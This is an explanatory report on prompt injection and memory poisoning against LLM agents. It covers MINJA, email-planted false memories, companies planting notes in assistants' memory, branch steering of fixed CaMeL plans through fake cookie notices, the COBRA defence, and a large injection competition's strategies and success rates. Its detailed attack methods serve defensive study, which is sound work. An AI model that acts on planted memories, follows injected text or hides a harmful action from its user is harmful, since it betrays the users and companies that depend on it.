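1. In March, vendor 217 writes that a second lorry always brings any missing pallets, and that the warehouse records them at the end of the month.
2. The agent replies, and then summarises the session. The summary includes the claim about the second lorry but not who made it.
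3. The software stores the summary with a vector, so that a later search can find it.
4. In May, vendor 217 bills for 46 pallets after delivering 40. The software searches the memory for entries close to this task and adds the note to the context.
5. The agent sees the gap, reads the note and answers "pay".

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, write this cycle as two functions. If M is the memory, τ a session and x the user's request, then

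M_t = U(M_{t−1}, τ_t) and c_t = ρ(M_{t−1}, x_t)

Before session t, a retrieval function ρ picks the memory entries c_t that the agent reads, and after the session an update function U updates the memory. If an attacker plants text in one session, the agent can read the resulting entries in any later session.

The supplier plants nothing in May, so a filter that scans the May invoice finds nothing. A rule to accept delivery figures only from the warehouse may not help either, because the claim now looks like the agent's own knowledge. The note can also affect every later invoice from vendor 217 and, if several agents share the memory, all of their decisions.

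But an attack that relies on storage can also fail at more points, because the agent has to save the planted claim, find it again at the right moment, and then act on it.

### Planting entries by asking questions

*AgentPoison* (2024) presents an early attack on three kinds of agent. The attacker plants entries in the agent's memory and tunes a trigger phrase so that any request containing the phrase retrieves those entries. According to *Ground Truth First* (2026), retrieval succeeded 82% of the time and the whole attack succeeded 62.6% of the time. The attacker needs write access to the memory and a way to get the trigger into the victim's request, which few outsiders have.

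Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, removed both requirements. Their attack, MINJA, needs only an ordinary account on an agent whose users share one memory. On an agent that looks up medical records, it works like this:

1. The attacker asks a normal question about patient A and adds a claim that A's data is now stored under patient B.
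2. The agent accepts the claim, looks up B, and saves the question with its reasoning.
3. The attacker asks similar questions with less and less of the claim. The agent imitates its earlier records and keeps looking up B, until the memory holds normal questions about A with the false step in the answer.
4. A doctor asks about A. The agent retrieves those records, repeats the false step and returns B's data.

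Patient B exists and the doctor may be allowed to see the record, so this is a valid but harmful choice.

The researchers tested three agents, mostly with 15 planted questions per target. On average, 98.2% of these questions produced the intended record, and the agents later followed the false reasoning in 76.8% of tests. This last rate was 57.0% for swapped patients, 90.0% for swapped medicines and 98.9% for a shopping agent running GPT-4o.

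### Planting entries by email

An attacker can't query someone else's personal agent but can email its owner. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, tested this kind of attack on five memory systems and four models in a simulated office. In one example, an email falsely announces a colleague's new address, and the agent later sends the colleague's mail there.

Each agent first built a memory from five days of ordinary office events. Across 16 scenarios, the agents saved about 98% of the planted texts, and the attack later changed what they did about 60% of the time. PromptArmor, the detector that missed most hidden text in CVs, caught 85% of the texts written as orders but only 6% of those written as false facts or polite requests.

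Dash and colleagues compared OpenClaw with Hermes, another personal agent, both running gpt-oss-120b. In the table, "Used" means the share of saved entries that affected a later session.

| Planted text | OpenClaw, saved | OpenClaw, used | Hermes, saved | Hermes, used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order to save something | 18.3% | 44.2% | 42.7% | 86.3% |
| Order that takes effect when the user agrees to something | 67.9% | 13.8% | 76.0% | 92.8% |
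| Claim repeated until a summary includes it | 45.1% | 11.3% | 85.2% | 69.9% |
| False fact | 8.3% | 5.9% | 64.5% | 42.1% |
| Invented record of a past success | 31.7% | 11.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% |

A false fact got through both stages about 27% of the time on Hermes (0.645 × 0.421) and 0.5% of the time on OpenClaw. Hermes saves to memory more readily and puts its memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, which helps it remember its user but also exposes it to this attack. OpenClaw reads its memory only when the model searches it.

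OpenClaw is still vulnerable despite its low rates. In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write the malicious email. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent saved the false memory, gave the user no sign of it, and acted on it in a later session. When the agent checked mail in the background, attacks on OpenClaw succeeded in 87.5% of 56 cases with GPT-5.4 and in 71.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Simple hand-written orders never succeeded against either model, so a test that used only those would have missed the vulnerability.

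### Smaller effects in fuller memories

A planted entry can be much less effective when the memory already holds genuine ones. Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, repeated the MINJA attack on a medical agent, using one pair of patients and 50 versions of the false claim. With an empty memory, the attack succeeded 62% of the time against GPT-4o-mini and 53% against Llama-3.1-8B. When the memory already held six correct records, two of them about the same patient, the rates fell to 6.7% and 0%.

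The attacker planted only two questions here, but doubling that number made little difference. Having the agent read ten records at a time instead of three brought the attack's success rate back up to 38% and 27%. Dong and colleagues had also varied the number of harmless questions. Increasing it from 25 to 100 cut the success rate for swapped patients from 68.9% to 31.1%, but the rate stayed above 80% for medicines and shopping. They suggest that questions about patients are short and alike, so harmless ones easily crowd out the planted ones. If that carries over to invoices, it would be harder to lie about a supplier with years of records than about a new one.

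Yang and colleagues ran the broadest test, planting one text in one tool result and following five memory systems through a series of later tasks. When the memory started empty and all the tasks were of one kind, text tuned to each system affected between 9% and 46% of GPT-5.6 Luna's later tasks. They then mixed different kinds of task and first filled the memory with about 50 harmless conversations:

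| Memory system | Later tasks affected | Runs with at least one affected task |
|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 4.7% | 31.5% |
| Graphiti | 1.5% | 12.9% |
| Letta | 0% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 2.6% | 21.8% |
| Memora | 5.3% | 45.2% |

The mix of tasks accounts for some of the drop, but every system also did better with the harmless conversations than without them. The risk looks quite different in the two columns. A run had about 21 later tasks, so 5.3% is about one affected task per run, which may be enough to cause harm if the agent makes payments.

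These rates can also miss some of the harm. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) points out that planted entries may push genuine ones out of the results without producing the attacker's answer. If the invoice agent reads five notes per supplier, five irrelevant planted notes could displace the one recording that vendor 217 has under-delivered before.

### Companies that ask assistants to remember them

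Businesses already try to plant favourable notes about themselves in AI assistants' memory. In February, Microsoft (2026) reported on links behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on company websites. Clicking one opens the visitor's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains a request for a summary of the page, along with an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future.

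Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers looked at links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies, in fields including health, finance and law. All 31 were real businesses, and one sold security products. Some prompts contained whole paragraphs of marketing copy for the assistant to save. Free tools generate the buttons, and their makers advertise them as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

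The company's text arrives as the user's own message, so training a model to rank users above tool results gives no protection. Once the assistant has saved the note, it may favour the company in a conversation weeks later, when the user has forgotten the click.

Microsoft counted only attempts, and nobody knows how many recommendations these notes have changed. Microsoft says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier in its own Copilot.

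### Recording where an entry came from

Memory retrieval, like document search, ranks entries by similarity, not trust (*The Price of Safety*, 2026). One remedy is to give each entry a trust score, but attackers can easily manipulate a score based on the entry's wording. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues tried a score that relied heavily on a model's judgement. With GPT-4o-mini, the system rejected all 23 candidate entries, including harmless ones. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it gave 82 entries a perfect score, 54 of them poisoned.

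*When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) proposes that the source should cap the score:

trust = min(trust in the source, trust in the content)

If the supplier's email rates 0.3 for its source and 0.9 for its confident wording, the average is 0.6, but the minimum is 0.3. Any summary of the claim also has to keep the low score, or the summary in step 2 would make the claim look more reliable than it is. *Forget to Improve* (2026) tested small models and found that planted entries succeeded about 80% of the time when their source wasn't recorded and never when it was. When the attacker could forge the source, success rose to at most 30%.

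A correct source doesn't prevent every mistake. *Is it my preference?* (2026) describes an attack in which a post truthfully states someone else's preference and the agent saves it as its own user's. The company also has to decide which matters each source has authority over.

### Asking before saving

Torres and colleagues put a model in front of the memory to judge each candidate entry. In the middle of their three policies, the model scores the entry's type, from 0 for a fact to 1 for an instruction, and its origin, from 0 for unknown to 1 for the user. The software then calculates

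vulnerability = type × (1 − origin)

and rejects the entry if the result is 0.6 or more. It also rejects entries that seem useless. An instruction from an untrusted email (origin 0.2) scores 0.8, so the software rejects it. But the claim about the second lorry is a fact, so it scores 0 × 0.8 = 0, and would score 0 from any source. This probably helps explain why the policy still admitted at least 70% of the planted entries with GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

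The strictest policy checks, among other things, whether an entry could change the agent's behaviour. It admitted about 15% of planted entries on average with three of the models, but 77% with the small Llama-3.1-8B. Adding a second check when the agent reads its memory reduced the attack's overall success to below 12% for those three models and to 20% for Llama, with little loss of utility in the simulated office. The attackers in this test didn't know about the defence.

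Checking entries one at a time can also miss notes that are harmful only in combination. One note might say that vendor 217 often splits its deliveries, and another that the warehouse records second lorries late. Neither looks harmful, but together they seem to justify paying for pallets that never came. *MemPoison* (2026) found that checks made before saving were much less effective against attacks that combine entries or depend on a later trigger. An alternative is to monitor the agent's behaviour, but *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers* (2026) cites work in which this almost always raised false alarms on harmless use that followed the same pattern as an attack.

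The agent could also ask its user. Zhang and colleagues tested a weaker version of this, in which the user asks the agent to list what it checked and did. With GPT-5.4 on OpenClaw, this request reduced the share of cases in which the attack succeeded unnoticed from 75.0% to 1.8%. But the false memory still affected later behaviour in 48.2% of cases, so the request helps only if someone reads the reply and deletes the memory.

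### Expiry, separation and removal

If the invoice agent deleted its notes after 30 days, the March claim would be gone by May, but so would any genuine agreement from March. Deletion limits how long a planted entry can do harm, but the entry can still do harm before it is deleted. Dong and colleagues point out that an attacker can plant one just before the victim's request.

Giving each user a separate memory stops MINJA from reaching other users unless the attacker takes over an account, but users no longer benefit from each other's records. Separation does not protect against a malicious email, which goes straight into the victim's own memory. In a June post on protecting memory, Microsoft (2026) recommends that ordinary software, not the model, enforce the separation.

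Deleting a planted note may not remove its claim, because an agent that acts on the note may save an account of what it did that repeats the claim. In Yang and colleagues' tests with tuned text, 37–63% of the later sessions that retrieved planted content got at least some of it from entries that the agent had created or rewritten after the original. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) addresses this by recording which agent wrote each entry, how the entry arrived, how trusted the writer was, and every later change, so that an investigator can isolate everything from one writer.

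Deleting the notes doesn't recover the €18,400, and the agent may have wrongly paid other invoices because of them. Microsoft's Copilot logs each change to its memory, and the company aims to trace content from its source to the saved entry and on to the answers it influenced. With a log like that, the manufacturer could list every invoice the agent paid after reading the note about the second lorry.

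## Can a plan fixed in advance still be steered?

The invoice agent chooses its next step each time a tool returns something, so planted text in anything it reads could change what it does. CaMeL, a system Google DeepMind published in 2025, instead settles all the steps before the agent reads anything from outside. This makes it much harder for an attacker to add a step, but if the plan is to pay when the invoice is valid, the attacker can still try to make the invoice look valid.

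### A program written in advance

CaMeL builds on the dual-model design, in which a planner never reads untrusted text and a quarantined model reads it but can't act. It works like this:

1. The planner reads the user's request and the list of tools, and writes a short program in a restricted version of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs a fact from untrusted text, the interpreter gives the text to the quarantined model and stores the answer in a variable.
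4. The interpreter labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. A value that depends on other values inherits their labels.
5. Before each tool call, a policy (a short function that someone wrote beforehand) checks the values and their labels, and allows or refuses the call.

Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, goes through a request to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder. The program would be roughly this:

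```
email = get_last_email()
address = quarantined_model("Find Bob's address", email)
send_email(address, "See you at the meeting tomorrow")
```

The email came from outside, so the interpreter labels the address as coming from outside too. A policy might allow messages to addresses the user already trusts and require the user's approval for any others. Planted text in the email can't add a fourth line to the program, because the planner finished it before the interpreter fetched the email. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues explain in *CaMeLoT* (2026) that an injection that reaches the quarantined model can only change the value of a variable.

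An attacker can steer a fixed plan by changing a value it uses. In Willison's original dual-model design, the quarantined model could return the attacker's address instead of Bob's, and the system would send a document there. CaMeL's labels and policies guard against this, but somebody has to write and maintain the policies. Willison is nervous about leaving that to users, and says he finds such policies hard even after two decades in application security.

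### Control flow and data flow

Control-flow integrity means that only steps in the approved plan can run. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) made it fail in a system of three agents that each used CaMeL. The user asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. The applicant database contained a planted instruction to send the data to an outside email address as well.

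The agent that read the database and the agent in charge both followed their programs. But the agent in charge included the summary in its request to a third agent, which handled messages. That agent's planner treated the whole request as coming from its user and wrote a program that also emailed the outside address.

Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and data between agents separately, so that no planner reads the data. In a benchmark based on *AgentDojo*, an average of 0.2% of attacks across five models succeeded against separate CaMeL agents without the fix, all by crossing between agents in this way, and none succeeded with it.

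Data-flow integrity means that untrusted data can't change values or outcomes beyond what the user authorised. It fails when Bob's document goes to the attacker's address, because the program runs exactly the planned steps but with a recipient the user never approved.

A plan can also contain branches, such as one set of steps for a valid invoice and another for an invalid one. Untrusted data can then determine which branch runs without breaking control-flow integrity, because both branches were already in the plan. In a branch steering attack, the attacker supplies a false observation that makes the agent take a harmful branch.

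### Planning for an unseen screen

A computer-use agent operates a computer by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. Ordinary agents look at the screen after every action, but a protected planner can't, because the screen may show a web page that an attacker wrote. Since it can't check whether a browser is open, which site is showing, or whether a cookie notice is covering the page, it has to write steps for each possibility.

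Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL to this setting with a planning method called NOVA. At each stage, the program uses a quarantined vision model to describe the screen. Another model call compares the description with one of the planner's guesses, such as that a cookie notice is visible. The interpreter uses the result to choose a branch before it clicks or types.

They compared these plans with CaMeL's plans for *AgentDojo*, where agents use tools with fixed functions, and with computer-use plans written without NOVA's instructions. These are the averages per plan:

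| | *AgentDojo* | Computer use, without NOVA | Computer use, with NOVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 51.8 | 71.6 | 213.3 |
| Tool calls | 4.9 | 19.8 | 41.1 |
| Branches | 3.7 | 11.3 | 39.7 |
| Branches that depend on a model's output | 1.9 | 7.9 | 24.2 |

Roughly half of the steps in a computer-use plan are fallbacks that don't run on a given occasion, but they are still useful. Foerster and colleagues tested the protected agent on 60 tasks that UI-TARS, a small vision model, had completed without a separate planner. Within three attempts, the agent completed 18.3% of these tasks with the basic plans and 58.3% with NOVA.

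A false observation might change the agent's route at any branch that depends on a model's output. A NOVA plan has about 24 such branches, compared with two in an *AgentDojo* plan.

CaMeL's policies are also harder to apply here. A policy can apply different rules to a tool that sends email and one that reads a calendar, but a click at a given point on the screen might open a harmless tab or confirm a bank transfer. Foerster and colleagues therefore left the policies out and tested the fixed plan alone.

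### The fake cookie notice

Many websites show a cookie notice that visitors have to dismiss before they can do anything else. A browsing plan therefore usually includes a branch that finds and clicks the button if a cookie notice is visible.

Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie notice inside an advertising banner. The vision model reported a cookie notice and gave the position of its button. The agent clicked it and arrived at the attacker's website. The plan already included the click, so the banner didn't need to contain any instructions for the agent.

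The attack always worked when the plan's cookie routine closely matched the usual one. It failed against some plans that looked specifically for buttons, because a simple image advertisement can't contain a real button.

The researchers also got past websites that check where their advertisements lead. The first fake notice sent the agent to a harmless site with looser checks, and a second fake notice there sent it to the attacker. This works because a plan that visits several sites must handle several cookie notices, and each search for one accepts whatever notice is on the screen.

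They then tried two ways of checking the vision model's answer. One gave a second model the page structure, which is the browser's own list of what is on the page. Simple banners are labelled as advertisements in that list. The other gave a different model the screenshot and the vision model's answer. They tested this second check on more advanced banners, where the attacker can write HTML and replace the advertisement label.

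| Check | Fake notices caught | False alarms on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Page structure, against simple banners | 6 of 10 | 4 of 17 |
| Second model, against HTML banners | 5 of 10 | 3 of 17 |

Ten runs are too few to measure the detection rates precisely, since 6 out of 10 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%. But even if the true rates are higher, the false alarms are a problem. Each check wrongly stopped 3 of the 8 browser tasks within five attempts because it classified a real cookie notice as fake. Making the checks less strict would let more fake notices through.

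A subtler attack got past both checks. The user wanted to browse a database of natural products on a medical website. The researchers altered the pixels of a banner on the page so that the vision model instead chose a link to a particular drug, with the explanation that the drug was a natural product. Neither check flagged the click because it landed on a real link, not on the banner. This attack is harder than drawing a fake notice because the attacker needs access to the vision model's inner workings to compute the pixels.

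Foerster and colleagues expect more serious harm to be harder to cause. Sending an agent to the wrong website takes one false answer from the vision model. Stealing money takes a plan that already includes a transfer, an agent that is logged in to the bank, and at least two false answers that fit together, such as the positions of the recipient field and the confirm button. But an agent that pays suppliers already has the transfer in its plan and access to the account. If the attacker is a supplier on file, one false answer about the invoice may be enough.

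### A benchmark for wrong turns

*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, October 2026) introduced STEER-Bench, a benchmark of 101 tasks. The tasks include bank transfers, warehouse logistics and changes to a patient's dose. Some have several attacks, for a total of 199. An attack succeeds if the record of the agent's actions shows the specific harm the researchers defined for it.

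Of these attack configurations, 74 can be run against ordinary agents. The rest need features that those agents lack, such as approval of site descriptions. Attacks succeeded in 67 of the 74 configurations (90.5%) against an ordinary agent running UI-TARS. They succeeded in 65 (87.8%) against the CaMeL agent with NOVA, which used GPT-5 as its planner and UI-TARS to read the screen.

A difference of two attacks is too small to mean much, so fixing the plan gave almost no protection here. However, both agents relied on the same small vision model, and the CaMeL agent had no data-flow policies. These results don't show how often a leading model would misread the same pages.

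### Limiting what each branch can do

Zingrillo and colleagues also built a defence, COBRA, which sets limits on every branch before the agent starts:

1. The planner writes a branching program from the user's request and from descriptions of websites and tools that the user has approved.
2. Ordinary software finds the branches and actions in the program.
3. The planner, still without any outside text, lists the destinations, tools and values that each branch may use.
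4. As the program runs, COBRA applies the limits of the current branch together with those of any branches that contain it. Permissions from a branch end when the program leaves it.
5. Two filters, one for web requests and one for MCP calls, block anything outside those limits.

COBRA checks the web request that a click triggers because the request may include an operation, a recipient and an amount, while the click is only a position on the screen. If the current branch allows a price of $40, for example, the filter blocks a request with $80 in the price field.

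If a task needs an important value that neither the user nor an authorised source has supplied, COBRA asks the user for it before starting. For example, when told to send an order to the saved delivery address, it asked the user to type the address, because an attacker might have changed the saved one. It asked for clarification in 20 of 22 such cases.

The researchers also tested what happened after the question, using a simulated user and 11 tasks. When the user typed the missing value and there was no attack, COBRA completed 10 of the 11. When the user told it to go ahead with the value on file, it stopped safely every time. No attack succeeded with either answer, but a user whose tasks keep stopping after they give permission might well switch the defence off.

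COBRA's limits can be only as precise as the website's description. Without one, COBRA can only restrict which sites the agent contacts. In tests on WASP, an older benchmark, this blocked the five attacks that sent requests to other sites but none of the 14 that misused the site the agent was already using. One of those 14 added an access key to a software project when the user had only wanted to post a comment. With descriptions of the sites' operations, COBRA blocked all 19.

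### What the protections contributed

None of the 199 attacks in STEER-Bench succeeded against the complete COBRA system. COBRA kept 97% of the utility on tasks without an attack, but blocked legitimate actions in 4 of 138 clean runs.

To see which protections mattered, the researchers divided the attacks into nine groups and switched off the protection that each group was meant to test:

| Protection switched off | Attacks | Attack success |
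|---|---|---|
| Limits on values in web requests | 26 | 100% |
| Limits on destinations | 24 | 100% |
| Checks on MCP calls | 15 | 67% |
| Shared limits for web requests and MCP calls | 72 | 100% |
| Rules on where important values may come from | 33 | 55% |
| Detection of changed site or tool descriptions | 5 | 80% |
| Separation of planning from reading | 9 | 67% |
| Ending permissions when a branch ends | 10 | 100% |
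| Combining the limits of nested branches | 5 | 80% |

In total, 174 of the 199 attacks (87.4%) succeeded with the relevant protection off, and another protection or the model itself stopped the rest. So every protection in the table prevented some harm that the others would have missed.

The same team built the defence and the benchmark, and grouped the attacks by the protection that should stop them, which makes the zero less surprising. The limits can also be wrong, since a model writes them. The researchers worked out the correct limits by hand for 30 cases, and the planner's limits gave the right decisions in 28. In one of the other two, the limits blocked something the user had authorised, and in the other they allowed something the user had not.

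The agent kept 97% of its utility on STEER-Bench but lost more on ordinary computer tasks. On 361 tasks from another benchmark, with up to five attempts at each, Claude Sonnet 5 completed 51.0% as an ordinary agent and 38.8% when it filled both roles in COBRA. The planner still has to predict screens it can't see, and it sometimes gets them wrong.

### If the invoice is valid, pay

Zingrillo and colleagues acknowledge that checking requests against COBRA's limits does not show whether a branch condition is true. If the planner detects that the user's permission depends on information available only from untrusted content, COBRA is supposed to ask the user before it starts. But the tests of this feature covered missing values such as addresses, and the researchers don't claim that it can reliably verify other facts.

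Suppose the planner writes this program for the invoice agent:

```
valid = quarantined_model("Is this invoice valid?", invoice)
if valid:
    pay(vendor, invoice_total)
else:
    hold(vendor)
```

If the quarantined model believes vendor 217's story about the second lorry, it returns "true" and the program pays the full €18,400.

The plan is intact, so control-flow integrity holds. Data-flow integrity fails under Zingrillo and colleagues' definition, because the company authorised payment only for valid invoices. But COBRA's filters might not detect a problem. If the "pay" branch allows payments to vendor 217 up to the €18,400 on the purchase order, this payment is within its limits. A forged warehouse entry could have the same effect because, as Choi and colleagues point out, a fixed plan still acts on whatever data it receives.

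CaMeL's labels could at least record that the payment depended on the invoice. In the strict mode that *PolicySniff* (2026) describes, actions in a branch inherit the label of the branch's condition. A policy could then block the payment or require a person's approval. But every payment depends on an invoice, so the policy would do the same to payments to honest suppliers.

The labels can also miss a dependency. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found that when a branch changes a variable, CaMeL updates the variable's label only if the program takes that branch. Their example leaks a customer's bank balance, but the same gap could affect a payment:

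```
decision = "pay"
if quarantined_model("Is anything wrong?", invoice):
    decision = "hold"
```

If planted text gets the quarantined model to return "false", the program skips the last line. The decision stays at "pay" and is still labeled as coming from the planner, even though the attacker's text determined the result. Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language that tracks such dependencies, with computer-checked proofs that the tracking is correct.

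*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) proposes a further requirement called judgment integrity, which means that an agent's decision should depend only on the parts of the untrusted data that are relevant to the task. An instruction to approve the invoice would be irrelevant in this sense. The story about the second lorry is harder to exclude, because the agent needs to know whether the missing pallets arrived.

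A better plan would skip that question and pay for the pallets the warehouse counted, at the price on the purchase order:

```
delivered = warehouse_count(order)
pay(order.vendor, delivered * order.price)
```

That comes to €16,000, whatever the notes contain. If the company wants to keep the validity check, it can use the same calculation to cap payments in the "pay" branch. An attacker who gets the quarantined model to return "true" would then get no more than the company already owes.

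The company could also check the plan before it runs. Nikolaou and colleagues' CaMeLoT maps every route a program might take and rejects the program if any route breaks a rule. One of their rules forbids an agent from disconnecting a computer from the network before confirming which computer is involved. A similar rule could forbid any payment until the program has called the warehouse. This would catch a plan that left out the call, but not a mistake in the warehouse's records.

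Some decisions have no such record. If a customer writes that a vase arrived broken, the shop's systems may show only that the parcel arrived. A refund agent can limit the refund to the price of the vase and send it only to the card used to buy it. To find out whether the vase is broken, the shop would need evidence beyond the customer's message, such as an inspection of the returned vase.

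## How vulnerable are current systems, and what has been seen in real use?

Most tests of agents don't measure how often planted text changes a decision between allowed options, such as whether to grant or refuse a refund. *AgentDojo* and similar benchmarks check for actions that the agent should never take, such as sending money to the attacker's account. An invoice agent could switch from "hold" to "pay" on every attacked invoice and still pass such a test, because each payment would go to a supplier on file.

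### Running every case twice

A paired test can detect the switch. The tester runs the same cases with and without the planted text, keeps everything else the same, and compares the two answers to each case. Suppose the manufacturer tries this on 200 invoices that deserve "hold" and gets these results:

| | "Pay" with planted text | Another answer with planted text |
|---|---|---|
| "Pay" without planted text | 8 | 6 |
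| Another answer without planted text | 50 | 136 |

The agent pays 58 of the 200 attacked invoices (29%) and 14 of the 200 clean ones (7%). When the attack is added, the agent switches to the attacker's option on 50 invoices and away from it on 6, a net rise of 44 out of 200, or 22 percentage points.

If *b* cases out of *n* switch to the attacker's option and *c* switch away, the 95% margin of error is about

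1.96 × √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² / *n*) / *n*

Here that is 1.96 × √(56 − 9.68) / 200, or 0.067. The rise is therefore 22 points, give or take about 7.

In this example, using two separate sets of 200 invoices would have widened the margin only slightly, because the agent rarely pays a clean invoice that it should hold. Pairing helps more when the agent makes many mistakes. If it had paid 100 of the invoices both times instead of 8, with the same 50 and 6 switches, the margin would have been about 9 points with separate sets and still about 7 with pairing.

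Some of the switches may not be caused by the attack, since a model can answer the same question differently on a second run. Running the clean invoices twice would show how often that happens. Added text can also affect a model's answers regardless of its content, as random filler did in *Reasoning Hijacking*, so a careful tester would add a run with harmless notes of the same length.

The formula also assumes 200 separate cases. If the test set were ten lightly edited copies of each of 20 invoices, the real margin would be wider, because the copies contain less information than 200 different invoices.

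### Safety scores that don't agree

A company that picks the model with the best score on one safety benchmark may find that it ranks lower on another. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) ran twelve models on four benchmarks and compared the rankings. Agreement was 0.10 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (identical rankings).

The four benchmarks cover different risks. Some test whether an agent carries out harmful requests from its own user, for example, and others test indirect prompt injection. The result therefore suggests that a model's record of refusing harmful requests is a poor guide to how it handles an invoice containing a prompt injection. It doesn't show that two injection tests would give conflicting results.

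### A competition with 272,000 attempts

The best public figures on injection come from a three-week competition that the company Gray Swan AI ran with several AI developers and the British and American governments' AI institutes. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report the results in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* The 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes by attacking 13 models, nearly all from 2025, in 41 scenarios.

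Each scenario stopped an agent partway through a task and left a gap in an email, a file or a web page for the attacker's text. The attacker could read the conversation so far and knew which action to aim for. The organisers chose harmful actions that were close to the agent's ordinary work. In one scenario, a user asked for any urgent email, and the attacker had to get the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. An email assistant is allowed to do both, so this is a valid but harmful choice. The published success rates don't account for how often the agents would have taken the harmful action without the planted text.

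In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if a program found that the agent had taken the harmful action and a language model found that the agent's final reply kept the attack hidden from the user. Out of 271,588 attempts, 8,648 succeeded, or 3.2%. That total includes texts that participants tried privately before asking for a verdict. They submitted only 67,634 attempts for judging, and 12.8% of those succeeded.

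Success per attempt varied widely between models:

| Model | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% |
| Kimi K2 | 4.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% |

Within the Claude family, the more capable models resisted attacks better. Across all 13 models, the link between capability and resistance was weak enough that it could be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 score similarly on a hard science test, but attacks succeeded nearly twice as often against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

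The attack success rate also varied by setting. It was 4.8% against agents that called tools, 3.1% against agents that operated a computer through its screen, and 2.5% against coding agents. Gemini 2.5 Pro was especially vulnerable when operating a computer, with a rate of 16.2%.

### When the agent gives the attack away

The models look safer than they would be in some jobs because an attack counted as successful only if the model's reply also hid it. When Claude Opus 4.5 took the harmful action, its reply passed the second judge only 23.7% of the time. Its 0.5% success rate therefore implies that it took the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts. The corresponding figure for Gemini 2.5 Pro was about 16%.

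If an assistant says in its reply that it has just archived the contract email, the user can undo the damage. The invoice agent writes no reply that could reveal what it did, so the higher figures are the relevant ones for agents like it.

### What the attackers wrote

Dziemian and colleagues used language models to sort the attempts into 27 strategies, with about four per attempt. Planting text that imitates the model's own reasoning had the highest success rate (4.3%), followed by telling the model to switch off its critical thinking (4.1%) and promising rewards or threatening punishment (4.0%). These rates are so close that the choice among the top strategies hardly matters, especially since a few skilled people contributed a large share of the successes.

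Imitating reasoning may have worked partly because most of the models ran with their own reasoning switched off, to make the comparison fair to models that have none. When the researchers later reran a set of successful attacks on Kimi K2, 30% worked with reasoning on and 35% with it off.

One template, which presents the conversation as a simulation and the planted text as the simulation's control panel, worked unusually widely. With small changes in wording, it succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. A single participant produced all 63 of these successes.

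The researchers also collected 2,679 successful attacks and tried them on every model. The 44 that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44–81% of the time on the other models, depending on the model. None of the attacks collected against Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A company that tests a strong model with a public list of old attacks may therefore see none succeed, even if the model is vulnerable to other attacks.

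### One try or a hundred

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each try succeeds with probability *p* and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If each try independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has a 9.6% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries and a 63% chance in a hundred. At the 0.5% success rate per attempt against Claude Opus 4.5 in the competition, the chance over a hundred tries would be 39%.

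Real attempts aren't independent, as the competition shows. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 in 37 scenarios, or about 324 per scenario. If every attempt had the same 0.5% chance of success and people had spread their attempts evenly, they would have succeeded at least once in about 30 scenarios, but they did so in only 13. Some scenarios were evidently much harder than others, so more attempts at those achieved little.

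Figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card, the safety report published with a model, follow the same pattern. VentureBeat reports that attacks in one test succeeded 17.8% of the time with a single try and 78.6% of the time within 200 tries. If each try had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the overall success rate would have passed 99% after 24 tries. Anthropic's additional safeguards reduced the rate for 200 tries to 57.1%.

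Using an average rate in the formula therefore tends to overstate the danger of blind repetition. But an attacker who learns from each failure can do better, and the competition's participants could see how the agent responded before they tried again.

The number of tries an attacker gets also depends on what happens after a failure. A spammer can send 10,000 emails and lose nothing if most fail, but a supplier who hides text in invoices risks a clerk finding it. If each try has a 1% chance of success and each failure has a 10% chance of exposing the supplier, the chance of succeeding before being exposed is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.10), or about 9%, even with unlimited tries.

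Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on an agent's vulnerability in a single turn, because real attackers rarely know so much about the agent's conversation and tools. The bound holds for an average attempt by someone with less information, but not for a skilled attacker with many tries, because the average includes beginners' attempts and all the failures before a success.

### What developers publish

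A developer's figure for how often prompt injection succeeds means little without the number of tries, the type of agent and the safeguards in place. In early 2026, VentureBeat compared three developers' disclosures and found that only Anthropic published how attack success increased with repeated tries or how results differed with safeguards on and off.

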